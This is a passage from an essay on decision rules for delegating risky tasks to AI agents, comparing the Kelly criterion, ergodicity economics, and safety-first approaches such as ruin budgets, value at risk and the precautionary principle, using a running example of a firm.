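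At 100% the rule goes to the other extreme and forbids the task, even if the chance of an error falls to 1 in a trillion or each task saves $1 million. Like other absolute bans, this is unworkable if taken literally, since a firm that never uses AI can still lose everything to a fire or a lawsuit. If every option carries some chance of losing everything, they all score minus infinity and the rule can't rank them.

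If we count all of an owner's wealth, including money outside the firm, bankruptcy is rarely a total loss, but the rule's answer then depends on trivial sums. For a firm with a single owner, the rule rejects delegation if the owner has $13,000 outside the firm and accepts it if the owner has $15,000.

The rule gives more sensible advice when the firm can choose its exposure. Suppose it can limit how much an error destroys, but the saving per task shrinks in the same proportion. Each exposed dollar then earns 1/20,000 of a dollar on a successful task, and the Kelly formula gives an exposure of 80%, so the AI can reach $1.6 million. Each task saves $80, and an error leaves the firm with $400,000. The chance of an error is still 9.5% a year, because limiting exposure only reduces the damage an error does.

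In practice, the saving may not shrink in proportion to the exposure. An agent that pays invoices might save as much with access to one month's cash as with access to the whole account. In that case, the firm should cut the exposure to the least the task requires, whichever rule it follows.

An exposure of 80% is high but typical of the rule when failures are rare. Ziemba and MacLean, in *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing*, note that for an even-money bet with a 99% chance of winning, the Kelly stake is 98% of wealth. They consider the logarithm the riskiest utility function anyone should use. In one of their examples, an investment had an 80% chance of at least doubling, a 19% chance of breaking even and a 1% chance of total loss. The Kelly stake was 97.5% of wealth, but the investor Mohnish Pabrai put in 10%.

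### Fractional Kelly

Many gamblers and investors stake only a fixed part of the Kelly amount, a practice known as fractional Kelly. If c is that part, Thorp's approximation for many small bets gives

share of maximum growth kept = c × (2 − c)

chance of ever falling to a fraction x of starting wealth = x^(2/c − 1)

At full Kelly, the chance of losing half the starting money at some point is 1 in 2. Half Kelly reduces that chance to 1 in 8 and keeps 75% of the growth. Quarter Kelly reduces it to 1 in 128 and keeps 44% of the growth. Thorp reports that most gamblers and investors strongly prefer something close to half Kelly.

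The trade-off is a little worse in the running example, where losses are rare and large. Half Kelly exposes 40% of capital, or $800,000, and keeps about 62% of the maximum growth. But an error leaves the firm with $1.2 million instead of $400,000, which could easily decide whether it stays in business.

### Overestimating the edge

Fractional Kelly also protects against mistakes about the odds. Suppose the AI trader's true success rate is 55%, but its owner believes it is 60% and lets it stake 20%. The stake that maximises growth is 10%, and at double that amount growth is about zero. If the true rate is 52%, the trader's wealth shrinks by about 1.2% per bet, and after 100 bets it has typically fallen by about 70%. At quarter Kelly, a stake of 5%, it would still have grown slightly.

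Underestimating the edge does much less harm. An owner who believes the success rate is 55% when it is really 60% will stake 10% and earn growth of 1.5% per bet instead of 2.0%. Thorp therefore recommends assuming that the true edge is smaller than the estimate. Estimates also tend to be too high, for example because people mistake luck in past data for a pattern, or because competitors copy a strategy that works. According to *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of AI trading agents, most implementations of the rule use fractional Kelly because the full version is too sensitive to estimation error.

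Wang and colleagues use quarter Kelly for the same reason. They replayed 58 of their agent's past trading decisions under different staking rules. Equal stakes lost 10.7% of the money staked. Staking the same total in proportion to the agent's estimated edge lost 55.5%, because more of the money went to forecasts that were confident and wrong. Quarter Kelly made 15.9%, but only after other checks had removed 16 of the trades. With so few trades, luck may explain much of the difference.

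Overestimated edges also help explain the poor results in the football test by Grady and colleagues. All five models lost money on average, with average losses ranging from 8% to 90%, and 6 of the 25 runs ended with nothing. This was mainly because the models' predictions were less accurate than the bookmakers' odds. The right stake on most matches was therefore close to zero, however good the staking formula. In one run, a model found that it had no edge and cut its bets to pennies for the rest of the season.

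For the firm in the running case, the edge depends on the AI's error rate. The Kelly exposure is 80% of capital at an error rate of 1 in 100,000, 60% at 1 in 50,000, and zero at 1 in 20,000. An AI with an error rate of 1 in 20,000 has a 61% chance of completing a year of 10,000 tasks without an error, compared with 90% for an AI with a rate of 1 in 100,000. A year without errors would therefore give the firm little evidence on whether to expose most of its capital or none of it.

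### Divisible stakes and the long run

The growth rule assumes that the chooser can stake any fraction of wealth. Thorp shows that a minimum bet hardly matters to a gambler who starts with far more than the minimum. The assumption is more of a problem for a firm, because some permissions are all or nothing. An agent that can sign contracts in the firm's name may be able to commit the firm to more than it owns. Firms also fail well before their capital reaches zero.

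One remedy is to count only the capital above the level at which the firm would fail. If the firm needs $500,000 to keep operating, it can apply the rule to the other $1.5 million. The Kelly exposure is 80% of that, or $1.2 million, and an error leaves the firm with $800,000. The infinite penalty now applies to falling to $500,000, so the rule protects the firm from near-ruin. But the firm has to work out the $500,000 separately, because it can't be derived from the growth rule.

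The rule's advantages also take time to appear. In an example from Thorp, a gambler wins 51% of even-money bets, so the Kelly stake is 2% of the bankroll. After 10,000 bets, a gambler who stakes 2% has only about a 69% chance of being ahead of one who stakes 1% on the same bets. It takes about 160,000 bets to raise that chance to 98%.

The firm may have to wait even longer, because it makes only one error every ten years on average. Over a decade it has a 37% chance of making no errors and a 26% chance of making two or more. At 80% exposure, two errors would leave it with 4% of the capital it would otherwise have had. The firm would have replaced the AI many times before its actual error rate settled near the average. Ziemba and MacLean also warn that a run of bad results can destroy most of an investor's capital, however good the opportunities are and however long the investor continues.

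Kelly accepted that the argument for maximising growth weakens when the game has a fixed end. The best stake then depends on the gambler's utility, meaning how much they mind being broke compared with having a fortune. The economist Paul Samuelson later raised a similar objection. Supporters of the ergodicity argument hold that growth over time can replace utility altogether.

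## Does the ergodicity argument refute expected value?

An expected value is an average over everything that could happen, but a person or firm lives through only one sequence of events. The physicist Ole Peters argued in *Nature Physics* in 2019 that economists routinely overlook this difference. He says they assume without checking that risky quantities are ergodic, meaning that the average over many parallel cases equals the average over time in a single case. Peters and his colleagues propose an alternative called ergodicity economics, whose basic rule is to choose whatever makes wealth grow fastest over time.

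### The coin gamble

Peters's standard example is a repeated coin toss. Heads raises the player's wealth by 50% and tails cuts it by 40%, so each toss multiplies wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal chance. These average 1.05, so expected wealth grows by 5% a toss. But over time a player gets about as many heads as tails, and one of each multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of 10% in two tosses, or about 5% a toss.

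Two rounds show how both figures can be right. A player who starts with $1,000 has an equal chance of ending with $2,250, $900, $900 or $360. The average is $1,102.50, yet three players in four have lost money. After 100 rounds, the average is about $131,500, the median player has $5, and only 14% of players are ahead. Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021) explain in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* that a minority with extreme gains dominates the average. Here, more than half of the money belongs to the players who threw at least 71 heads, about 1 player in 62,000.

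Peters and Adamou (2026), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, conclude that the average is irrelevant to a single player, who has no access to the other players' winnings. They accept averages either when people actually pool their results or when the quantity is ergodic and the player continues long enough to experience the average.

Pooling wealth can turn the coin gamble's long-run loss into growth. If two players toss separate coins and split their combined wealth equally after every round, the long-run loss falls to about 0.2% a round. With three players, the shared wealth grows by about 1.6% a round, and with ten by about 4%. A lone player's wealth would also grow slightly if they could stake just a quarter of it each round, which is the Kelly stake.

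The problem disappears if the stakes don't depend on wealth. Suppose heads always adds $500 and tails always takes away $400, with credit available when the money runs out. The average gain is $50 a round, both across many players and for one player over time. In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014), Peters and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann call this additive repetition, as opposed to the multiplicative repetition of the original gamble. They think the multiplicative kind is closer to how wealth usually behaves, since a millionaire and a poor person are more likely to have the same chance of gaining 1% than of gaining $10,000. Under multiplicative repetition, fluctuations slow growth even when they leave the expected value unchanged.

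### From time averages to utility

Peters and Adamou's rule is to choose the option that will leave you richer than any alternative would, with a probability that approaches 1 over time. To calculate which option that is, they look for an "ergodicity transformation", a function of wealth, v(x), whose changes from round to round are ergodic.

For the coin gamble, v is the logarithm. Each toss adds ln 1.5 = 0.405 or ln 0.6 = −0.511 to the logarithm of wealth, however rich the player is. The expected change per round is therefore

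½ × 0.405 + ½ × (−0.511) = −0.053

Because every round has the same odds, a single player's average change over time also approaches this number, which corresponds to the loss of about 5% a round. Maximising long-run growth is therefore the same as maximising the expected change in v, as an expected-utility maximiser with the utility function v would do. Under additive repetition v is wealth, so the growth rule agrees with expected value.

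Peters and Adamou extend this match well beyond the two standard cases. They show that, for each utility function in a broad class, wealth could evolve in a way that would make it grow fastest under a policy of maximising expected utility. With square-root utility, for example, each round might either add 10 to the square root of a player's wealth or subtract 9 from it. A player with $10,000 would move to $12,100 or $8,281, while a player with $1 million would move to $1,020,100 or $982,081. Such a player's wealth would grow fastest if they maximised its expected square root. Peters had been harsher on square-root utility in *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (2011), where he objected that it does not represent growth over time and that arbitrary utility functions can excuse reckless behaviour.

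The two theories therefore use the same mathematics but disagree about where the curve comes from. In expected utility theory, it expresses a person's attitude, which may differ from other people's. In ergodicity economics, it follows from how wealth changes, so everyone in the same circumstances should use the same curve, and a person should switch curves when their circumstances change.

### The Copenhagen experiment

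Collins notes in *Risk and loss aversion in ergodicity economics* that multiplicative gambles alone can't distinguish a growth maximiser from a person with logarithmic utility. Meder and colleagues therefore gave 18 people in Copenhagen additive gambles on one day and multiplicative gambles on another. Participants began each day with 1,000 kroner, about $155. They first watched nine images, each with a fixed effect on their wealth. On the additive day an image added or subtracted up to 428 kroner, and on the multiplicative day it multiplied wealth by a factor between roughly a half and two.

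Participants then lay in a brain scanner and made 312 choices a day between two gambles, each offering a 50-50 chance of one of two images. They did not see the outcomes. At the end of the day, ten of their chosen gambles were drawn at random, and the results were applied to the money they took home.

In 25 of the 312 choices, linear and logarithmic utility favour different gambles. Participants took the logarithmic option 72% of the time on the multiplicative day and 49% on the additive day. The growth rule predicts less than half on the additive day, and 49% is only just under half, so these choices support the rule better for multiplicative gambles than for additive ones. Meder and colleagues also fitted a utility curve to all the choices, whose parameter is 0 for linear utility and 1 for logarithmic. The most likely values were 0.15 on the additive day and 1.15 on the multiplicative day,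 close to what the growth rule predicts.

Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, criticised an early version of this analysis for treating each choice as if it were the only one and its outcome went straight to the participant. Participants received only the combined result of ten gambles, so an expected-utility maximiser would have judged each choice by its effect on that final sum. Participants may also have been more cautious on the multiplicative day simply because multiplications are harder to follow than additions, which left them less sure of the odds.

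Later experiments have partly answered these criticisms. In *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*, Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2022) found that people were more cautious with multiplicative gambles, but only if they had to decide under time pressure. Respondents saw the sums or multipliers instead of images, according to *The Brussels Experiment*, a blog post from the team's university, VUB.

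Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, ran a larger version of the Copenhagen experiment, with 58 participants and an analysis plan registered in advance. Peters was a co-author. This time participants saw their wealth on the screen, every choice changed it immediately, and their pay depended on their final wealth. The group estimates were 0.10 for additive gambles and 1.06 for multiplicative ones, and all 58 people were more cautious with the multiplicative ones. People who were more cautious than others in one session also tended to be more cautious in the other.

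This is good evidence that people adjust their caution to the type of gamble within minutes. It is weaker evidence against expected utility. Skjold and colleagues tested a version of the theory in which each person applies one fixed utility curve to each choice separately, even though pay depended on final wealth. Performance pay also could not exceed about $730, so rare winning streaks could not raise the average payout as they do in the coin gamble. So caution with multiplicative gambles may have suited even a participant who cared only about average pay. Evidence of how people choose also does not establish how they ought to choose.

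### Why the long run does not bind everyone

Economists had rejected a similar case for growth maximisation long before 2019. *Fallacy of the log-normal approximation to optimal portfolio decision-making over many periods* (Merton and Samuelson, 1972) describes it as a misuse of the law of large numbers, which holds that the average of many independent results settles near its expected value. An investor's average growth rate does settle this way, but that does not mean every investor with a long horizon should maximise it.

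A calculation in Toda (2023), *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, shows why. An investor divides money between stocks and a safe asset, keeps the proportions fixed, and cares only about wealth at the end. For a common family of utility functions, the best share to hold in stocks is

share in stocks = m / (γ × σ²)

where m is the average extra return on stocks, σ is their volatility, and γ is the investor's aversion to risk. Maximising growth gives the same formula with γ set to 1, which is logarithmic utility. The number of years does not appear in it, so a cautious investor has no reason to behave more like a growth maximiser when the horizon is longer.

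Suppose that stocks return 5 percentage points a year more than the safe asset, with a volatility of 20%. The growth maximiser borrows to hold 125% of their wealth in stocks, while a more cautious investor with γ = 5 holds 25%. After 30 years, the growth maximiser has a 71% chance of being richer than the cautious investor. But the growth maximiser also has a 25% chance of ending up with less than the safe asset alone would have paid, compared with 11% for the cautious investor. The growth maximiser's chance of being the richer investor reaches 98% only after 400 years.

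Final wealth remains uncertain even over very long periods, although the average growth rate settles. After 100 years, one standard deviation in the growth maximiser's average growth rate is 2.5 percentage points a year, which is enough to multiply or divide final wealth by about 12. An investor who would hate to end up at the low end of that range can reasonably accept slower growth.

### Three rounds

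Doctor and colleagues also reject the claim that expected utility theory assumes ergodicity. The theory ranks probability distributions over outcomes. It applies just as well to a decision that one person makes once, and it does not require anyone to receive the average outcome. People who buy fire insurance also take account of a fire that will probably never happen, and they can do so without assuming that it happens to a parallel version of themselves.

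To show that growth can be a bad guide, Doctor and colleagues imagine someone with $10,000 who must choose between two processes that each last three rounds. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 in every round, with certainty. Process B multiplies wealth by 10 with a probability of 99.99%, and otherwise divides it by 10 to the power of 200,000, which leaves practically nothing. Measured in powers of ten, the average growth per round is

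A: −3

B: 0.9999 × 1 − 0.0001 × 200,000 = −19.0001

A person following the growth rule would therefore choose A and end up with a thousandth of a cent. Process B gives a 99.97% chance (0.9999³) of ending up with $10 million. The arithmetic is correct, and almost anyone would choose B.

The example depends on the growth rule's extreme penalty for near-total losses. Supporters can fairly reply that the rule is about the long run and that three rounds are too few. With these numbers, it takes about 6,900 rounds before A is more likely than B to leave the person richer. But then anyone using the rule must first decide whether their own horizon is long enough, which they can't determine from the growth rate alone.

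### Peters's reply

Peters (2020) replied to Doctor and colleagues in the same journal, and he and Adamou have since restated the case. They argue that an average over imagined worlds is irrelevant to an individual unless something in the real world, such as pooling or the passage of time, makes that average available. They also claim that someone who maximises expected utility is certain to lose utility over time unless the utility function matches the ergodicity transformation.

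That claim is too strong. The cautious investor in the stock example has a utility function that does not match, yet their wealth typically grows about 1.1 percentage points a year faster than the safe asset. They will almost surely fall behind a growth maximiser eventually, but Merton and Samuelson object that the investor may not mind.

Ergodicity economics also aims to explain choices under risk without appealing to psychology, and the debate over this has also stalled. Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, describe the programme as traditional growth maximisation with a new metaphysical justification, and argue that no general theory of risky choice can leave psychology out. Hulme, Peters and nine co-authors (2023) replied that Ford and Kay had misread the theory as applying only where no measurable uncertainty remains.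 In their *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics*, Ford and Kay stand by their criticism.

The coin gamble suggests that each side has a point. After 100 rounds, 14% of players are still ahead, so the outcome is quite uncertain. But this uncertainty means that a player must weigh a 14% chance of profit against an 86% chance of loss, and how to weigh them depends on what the player wants the money for.

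Toda calls the programme pseudoscience, mainly because it has produced few testable claims. That label now looks unfair, since Skjold and colleagues tested numerical predictions that could have failed, and Toda himself accepts that the stock-market formula is testable in principle. He is more persuasive when he objects that a rule for maximising the growth of wealth does not specify when to spend it. His example is a person who earns, spends and invests through youth, middle age and retirement. Standard economic theory can work out a plan from that person's income, returns and preferences, but the growth rule cannot. Doctor and colleagues make a similar point about parents who want to spend more while their children are young. A firm that pays out its savings every year faces the same question of when to spend.

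### One owner, many repetitions

Two of Peters's points hold despite these objections. A delegator lives through only one sequence of events and does not receive the average outcome across all possible sequences. Ruin also ends that sequence. Both points matter when an AI agent repeats the same risky action many times for one owner.

Suppose that 1,000 firms each delegate 10,000 tasks a year on the terms of the running case. In the first year, about 95 go out of business and the other 905 save $1 million each. An investor with an equal share in all the firms receives close to the average of $761,000 per firm if the errors are independent. Expected value is a good forecast for this investor, but the owner of a single firm will either save $1 million or lose the business.

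Running many copies of an agent does not by itself put the owner in the investor's position, because copies spread the risk only if each can reach a separate part of the capital. If 100 copies do 100 tasks each and all have access to the firm's money, they put the same $2 million at risk 10,000 times, and the chance of ruin is still 9.5%. If ten copies can each lose at most $200,000, the firm would survive a single error, though the loss would be painful.

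The owner should therefore judge the run of tasks as a whole. Expected utility theory allows this, and Doctor and colleagues insist on it when they apply utility to final outcomes. The ergodicity argument is a good reason to judge them this way, but whether the run is worth the risk still depends on how bad ruin would be for the owner.

Following the time average literally would lead the firm to a poor decision. Suppose its ordinary business earns $1 million a year and would never fail. If it delegates, it earns $2 million a year until the first ruinous error and nothing afterward. Its average income over unlimited time is then zero, so under this rule the firm should never delegate, however small the error rate. The Kelly criterion likewise rules out any chance of total loss.

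To get a usable answer, the owner has to decide how much the distant future counts. In the earlier calculation of the firm's lost future, delegation was a bad choice on average at a discount rate of 10% a year and a good one at 15%. Facts about averages over time don't determine which rate is right.

An owner may also want to know which rule the agent follows, but its routine choices reveal little about that. Price and Connaughton (2023), in *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles*, simulated artificial agents with different utility functions and found that they became harder to tell apart as they grew richer, because they came to make the same decisions. For example, an agent that maximises expected value always accepts a coin toss that adds $500 or takes away $400, while one with logarithmic utility refuses it if it has $1,000 but accepts it once it has more than $2,000.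 An owner who has only watched an agent handle sums that are small for the firm cannot tell whether it would also stake the whole firm on a bet that is favourable on average.

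## Can a cap on the chance of ruin guide delegation?

A firm using a safety-first rule starts by deciding how large a chance of bankruptcy it will accept. Expected value and the growth rule set no such limit, so the firm's chance of bankruptcy results from its other choices.

### Roy and Telser

The economist A. D. Roy proposed the first such rule in 1952, for investors. The investor names a disaster level d, the lowest result they can tolerate, and chooses the option least likely to fall below it. An investor who knows only an option's mean m and its standard deviation σ, a measure of spread, can still set an upper limit on that chance:

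chance of disaster ≤ σ² / (m − d)²

Roy's investor therefore looks for the option with the highest ratio (m − d) / σ, the number of standard deviations between the average result and disaster. If results follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, that option is also the least likely to end in disaster.

If the firm in the running case followed Roy's rule literally, it would never delegate, since doing nothing carries no risk of an AI error. In *Safety First and Hedging*, Telser (1955) instead set a fixed cap on the chance of disaster. The investor picks the option with the highest expected result among those that stay within the cap. Engineers call such a limit a chance constraint.

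### Why the ratio misjudges rare total losses

A year of full delegation in the running case earns $761,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about $741,000. A ruinous error always leaves the firm at least $1 million down for the year, so we can set d at −$1 million. The mean is then 2.4 standard deviations above d. The true chance of disaster is 9.5%, but it would be only 0.9% if earnings followed a normal curve. Roy's upper limit of 18% is correct, though nearly twice the true chance.

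The mistake grows as the AI improves. At an error rate of 1 in a million, the ratio is 7.9. On a normal curve, that implies a chance of disaster below 1 in 100 trillion, but the true chance is 1%.

The ratio can also rank options wrongly. Suppose another project has equal chances of losing $900,000 and gaining $2.4 million. It can't ruin the firm, but its ratio is only 1.1 because a large gain raises the standard deviation just as a large loss does. In *Safety Third*, Pav (2015) extended Roy's criterion to lopsided returns. Whether the extended version favours rare large gains over rare large losses depends on the investment's length, its expected return and the disaster level. For AI errors, the firm should estimate the chance of ruin directly.

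### How bad the tail is

A cap on the chance of disaster ignores how bad the disaster is. Value at risk, a common measure in finance, has the same flaw. The 5% value at risk is the loss that only 5% of outcomes exceed, and *Environmental contours and optimal design* (2020) criticizes it for ignoring how large those greater losses are. Conditional value at risk takes their size into account because it is the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes.

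In the running case, 90.5% of years have no capital loss, so the 10% value at risk is zero. The 10% conditional value at risk is $1.9 million. If the same error also cost customers $48 million, value at risk would still be zero, but conditional value at risk would rise to about $48 million.

Adding up separate values at risk can also understate the combined risk. Suppose two agents each have an independent 4% chance of losing $1 million. At the 5% level, each agent's value at risk is zero, but the chance that at least one fails is 7.8%, so their combined value at risk is $1 million. Conditional value at risk avoids this problem because the combined figure is never higher than the sum of the separate ones. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) calls it a "coherent" risk measure because of this and related properties.

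Conditional value at risk doesn't replace a cap on the chance of ruin. For a firm with $2 million, a 10% chance of losing $1.9 million has almost the same conditional value at risk as a 9.5% chance of losing $2 million, but only the second loss would ruin the firm.

### The ruin budget

A ruin budget is the total probability of ruin that a delegator accepts over a stated period. If the budget is B and each task carries an independent chance p of ruin, the number of tasks n must satisfy

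1 − (1 − p)^n ≤ B

For small probabilities this is roughly n × p ≤ B. With a budget of 1% a year, the firm in the running case can delegate about 1,000 tasks instead of 10,000. To delegate all 10,000, it needs an AI with an error rate near 1 in a million, and demonstrating that rate would take millions of trials.

| Yearly budget | Tasks allowed at the present error rate | Error rate needed for 10,000 tasks | Average gain from the tasks allowed |
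|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 1 in 10 million | $8,000 |
| 1% | 1,005 | 1 in 995,000 | $80,000 |
| 5% | 5,129 | 1 in 195,000 | $400,000 |
| 9.5% | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | $761,000 |

The period a cap covers matters as much as the percentage. A 1% chance of ruin each year adds up to nearly 10% over a decade, so a firm that wants to stay within 1% for the whole decade can delegate only about 100 tasks a year.

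### Sharing the budget

Boole's inequality makes a risk budget easy to divide because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, even if the events are correlated. If the estimates for each task are right and add up to no more than 1%, the firm's total chance of ruin is at most 1%. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) uses the inequality to divide an overall limit on the chance of failure among the separate constraints on a plan, allowing more risk where that improves the plan most.

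Suppose the firm can also delegate 150 contracts, each of which saves $1,000 and carries a 1-in-20,000 chance of ruin. A contract is five times as risky as an ordinary task but saves ten times as much, so contracts save twice as much for the same risk. Delegating all 150 carries about a 0.75% chance of ruin, which leaves room in the risk budget for 250 ordinary tasks, and the firm saves $175,000 in total. Splitting the budget equally between contracts and ordinary tasks would save $150,000.

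A limit on each task alone would lead to the opposite choice. If the firm banned any task with a chance of ruin above 1 in 50,000, it would reject every contract and approve all 10,000 ordinary tasks, whose combined chance of ruin is more than nine times its 1% budget.

In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated this kind of overspending with a budget in dollars. Fifty purchasing agents could each place orders of up to $50,000, and their owner would tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable losses in total. A price alert prompted them all to buy at once. With checks only on individual agents and orders, losses exceeded the owner's limit in all 300 runs and averaged 2.4 times the limit. With a thousand agents, losses reached 48 times the limit. A shared account that charged each order before it went through kept every run within the limit. Halting the agents once losses reached the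 limit worked less well, because orders already placed could not be recalled. If news of the losses arrived late, the losses reached 2.2 times the limit.

The shared account blocked most of the rush of orders, but once the budget ran out, routine purchases had to wait too. It also relied on accurate charges. The account charged each order at 52% of its value, which is cautious when the owner usually recovers three quarters of that value. When the alert also cut recovery to one quarter, the average loss rose to 75% of an order's value, and 59% of runs went over the limit while the account still showed them as safe. Boole's inequality holds even under correlation, but a shared cause can make all the estimates used in it too low at once.

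Total risk can stay under the cap even when one part exceeds its share. *CENTRY* (2026), a framework for monitoring AI risk, sets separate budgets for data, hardware and models, and notes that unused budget in one can hide an excess in another.

### What reserves can do

Classical ruin theory, which the Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg founded in 1903, studies an insurer that starts with a reserve, collects premiums steadily and pays claims at random times. For a delegator, the savings from using the AI correspond to premiums and the AI's errors to claims. If the savings exceed the average cost of errors, the delegator has some chance of never being ruined. If very large errors are also rare enough, the chance of ruin falls roughly exponentially as the starting reserve grows.

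For example, suppose an AI saves $1 million a year and makes 2.5 mistakes a year that cost $200,000 each on average. If the costs follow an exponential distribution and the firm keeps what it earns, then with a starting reserve of u dollars

chance of ever being ruined = ½ × e^(−u / 400,000)

A reserve of $1 million gives a 4% chance of ruin, and $2 million gives 0.3%.

The firm in the running case gets no such protection, because it pays out its savings. Suppose it kept them, and an error still cost $2 million. The first error would leave it with what it had saved so far, and it would be ruined only if another error followed soon afterwards. Its chance of ruin would be 0.5% in the first year, 1.3% in the second and 2.3% over its whole future, even if it delegated all 10,000 tasks every year. If it needed $500,000 to stay in business, its chance of ever being ruined would be 7%.

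Saving can therefore lower the chance of ruin more than cutting back on delegation can, but the owners have to wait for their money. The agent must also have no access to the savings, or an error could destroy them too.

### Thresholds and exclusions

Many delegation rules apply stricter standards to more serious actions. In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) let an agent act alone only if it probably has the right task, acceptable evidence, a permitted method and the authority to act. The required probability never falls as the action becomes more severe. In their example, an agent may rebook a domestic trip alone if the cabin class stays the same and the fare rises by no more than $200, but it must ask a person about an international trip.

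A threshold that rises with severity is also compatible with expected value. If a task gains $100, the break-even rule requires 95% reliability when a failure costs $2,000 and 99.995% when it costs $2 million. The 1% ruin budget requires 99.9999% reliability per task for 10,000 tasks, and more as the number of tasks grows. Armesto and Kolb handle accumulation with a separate check on the whole sequence of actions, which can prohibit steps that are acceptable individually. For example, a company may let someone draft or approve a payment, but not do both for the same one.

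Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, combines a budget with rules for each type of action. Software outside the AI model sets a price for each risky action and lets it proceed only if enough of a reserve remains. Otherwise it substitutes a safer step: a change to existing records becomes a preview, a deletion becomes a log entry, and a large payment becomes a draft for a person to approve. The dollar threshold for a large payment is the same however much of the reserve is left, so a big budget doesn't make a large refund count as routine.

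Some rules bar AI from certain actions, however large the expected benefit. The checklist from Arora and colleagues rules out agents for irreversible or high-stakes actions, yet their hospital discharge system, which can affect patients' safety, passes it because a clinician must approve the result. In practice, the exclusion applies to particular actions, and AI can still do the rest of the job. Such an exclusion is easier to enforce than a numerical cap when nobody can estimate the probabilities, but the firm gives up the savings from every action it excludes.

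### The precautionary principle

The strictest safety-first rule is the precautionary principle as Taleb and colleagues define it. Under this rule, nobody should take an action suspected of risking severe harm to the public unless its safety is nearly certain, and the burden of proof falls on its supporters. A long record without disaster is weak evidence of safety, because evidence of ruin arrives too late to act on.

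Taleb and colleagues apply the precautionary principle only to harm that can spread through a whole system. They would therefore judge small-scale nuclear power by ordinary cost-benefit analysis, since its dangers are well studied and can stay local, but would severely restrict genetically modified crops, which they think could spread uncontrollably. Critics reply that nothing is totally safe and that people take a risk whenever they cross the road. Taleb and colleagues answer that people look before they cross, and that one pedestrian's death does not cause everyone else's.

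By this standard, the bankruptcy of one firm calls for ordinary risk management. The principle could apply to AI if a failure could spread far beyond the firm that delegated the task. Applying it then depends on deciding which harms can spread, which can be as controversial as estimating a probability. The case against genetically modified crops, for instance, depends on the claim that they are fundamentally different from selectively bred crops, and their defenders deny this.

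### Is the cap arbitrary?

The running case gives no particular reason to set the cap at 1%. Arzac (1974), in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, argues that no cap can be identified in advance as best for an investor. He proposes finding the best option at every possible cap and then choosing among those options. The firm can do this with the table above, where each extra percentage point in the chance of ruin brings in about $80,000 more a year.

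Arzac also shows that someone who cares only about expected wealth and the chance of ruin, and who accepts the axioms of expected utility, must attach a fixed penalty to ruin on top of the money lost. In the running case, this leads back to the break-even rule. The firm would delegate everything or nothing unless the penalty were exactly $8 million, in which case 1,000 tasks would be as good as any other number.

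A cap makes more sense when tasks differ. A firm that delegates all its contracts but none of its ordinary tasks acts as if ruin would cost between $10 million and $20 million in total. If that range seems absurd to the owners, they should change the cap. Owners who can't put a price on their firm may still know that a 10% yearly chance of losing it is too much, and they will find it easier to choose a cap than a price.

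Huemer (2010) points out in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that a cap can also seem to contradict itself. Suppose two departments each plan to delegate work with a 0.9% chance of ruin. Each plan is within the 1% cap, but together they exceed it, so the cap allows either plan alone and forbids the two combined. A shared budget resolves this by allowing a plan only if it fits within the cap alongside what the firm has already approved. The firm still has to decide which departments and which years share a budget, and a different grouping can change which plans are allowed.

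### A cliff at the disaster level

A cap treats outcomes just above and just below the disaster level very differently, even when they are almost the same. If the level is $500,000, ending the year with $499,000 counts as ruin, but ending it with $501,000 doesn't. In *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, Stefánsson (2024) describes a government that will risk having a certain number of patients in intensive care for a large enough economic gain, but counts one more patient as a catastrophe that no gain can justify risking. If an unreliable expert predicts that there will be one more, the government must impose a lockdown whatever it costs.

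Making the boundary vague doesn't solve the problem. Each small step towards more patients and more income may look worthwhile, but the last policy in the series is clearly catastrophic, and so worse than the first. The government then either keeps cycling through the same policies or finds that none is permissible.

One reply is that some disasters are all or nothing. Stefánsson accepts for the sake of argument that human extinction may be one. Bankruptcy comes close when a lender can close the firm as soon as its capital falls below an agreed amount. Where the boundary is less clear, the firm can set several caps, such as a 1% chance of losing everything and a 5% chance of falling below $500,000. Each cap still has a sharp cutoff, but the decision no longer depends on only one.

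### Trivial cuts in risk

Bartha and DesRoches (2021), in *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities*, defend a rule of always choosing the option with the lower chance of catastrophe and comparing other benefits only if the chances are equal. A trivial cut in risk can therefore outweigh any gain. Before the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, began operating in 2008, a few critics warned that it might create a black hole that would destroy humanity. Stefánsson thinks they were almost certainly wrong, but under this rule even a minuscule chance that they were right would have been enough reason to cancel the experiment. Huemer likewise objects that zero tolerance for risk would forbid nearly everything.

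Telser's cap avoids this problem only while the firm's chance of ruin is below the cap. A firm at exactly 1% would have to refuse a $5 million gain that raised its chance of ruin to 1.01%. Under Mohammadi's design, a person can approve an action beyond the budget, and the system records it as a separate exception. The firm can then take an unusually good opportunity without raising the cap for everything else.

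Another response is to ignore extremely small risks. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that theories with absolute priorities can still give satisfactory guidance in risky situations. Stefánsson describes this approach as ignoring any outcome whose probability is tiny compared with that of the most likely alternative. But this creates a new boundary, where a tiny change in probability can still reverse the decision.

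The practical defence of absolute priority is stronger. Bartha and DesRoches argue that people sometimes have to act before they can estimate probabilities and values well enough to weigh them, and that a simple rule may then do better than a falsely precise calculation. Stefánsson agrees that a simple rule may do better, even in very important decisions. This defence does little to help the firm in the running case, which knows its probabilities.

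### When inaction can also ruin

Refusing to delegate can also be dangerous, for instance if rivals use AI to undercut the firm. A fixed cap may then rule out every option. In one of Arzac's examples, an investor divides money between two assets, and every mix has at least a 35% chance of ruin, so a lower cap can't help the investor choose between them.

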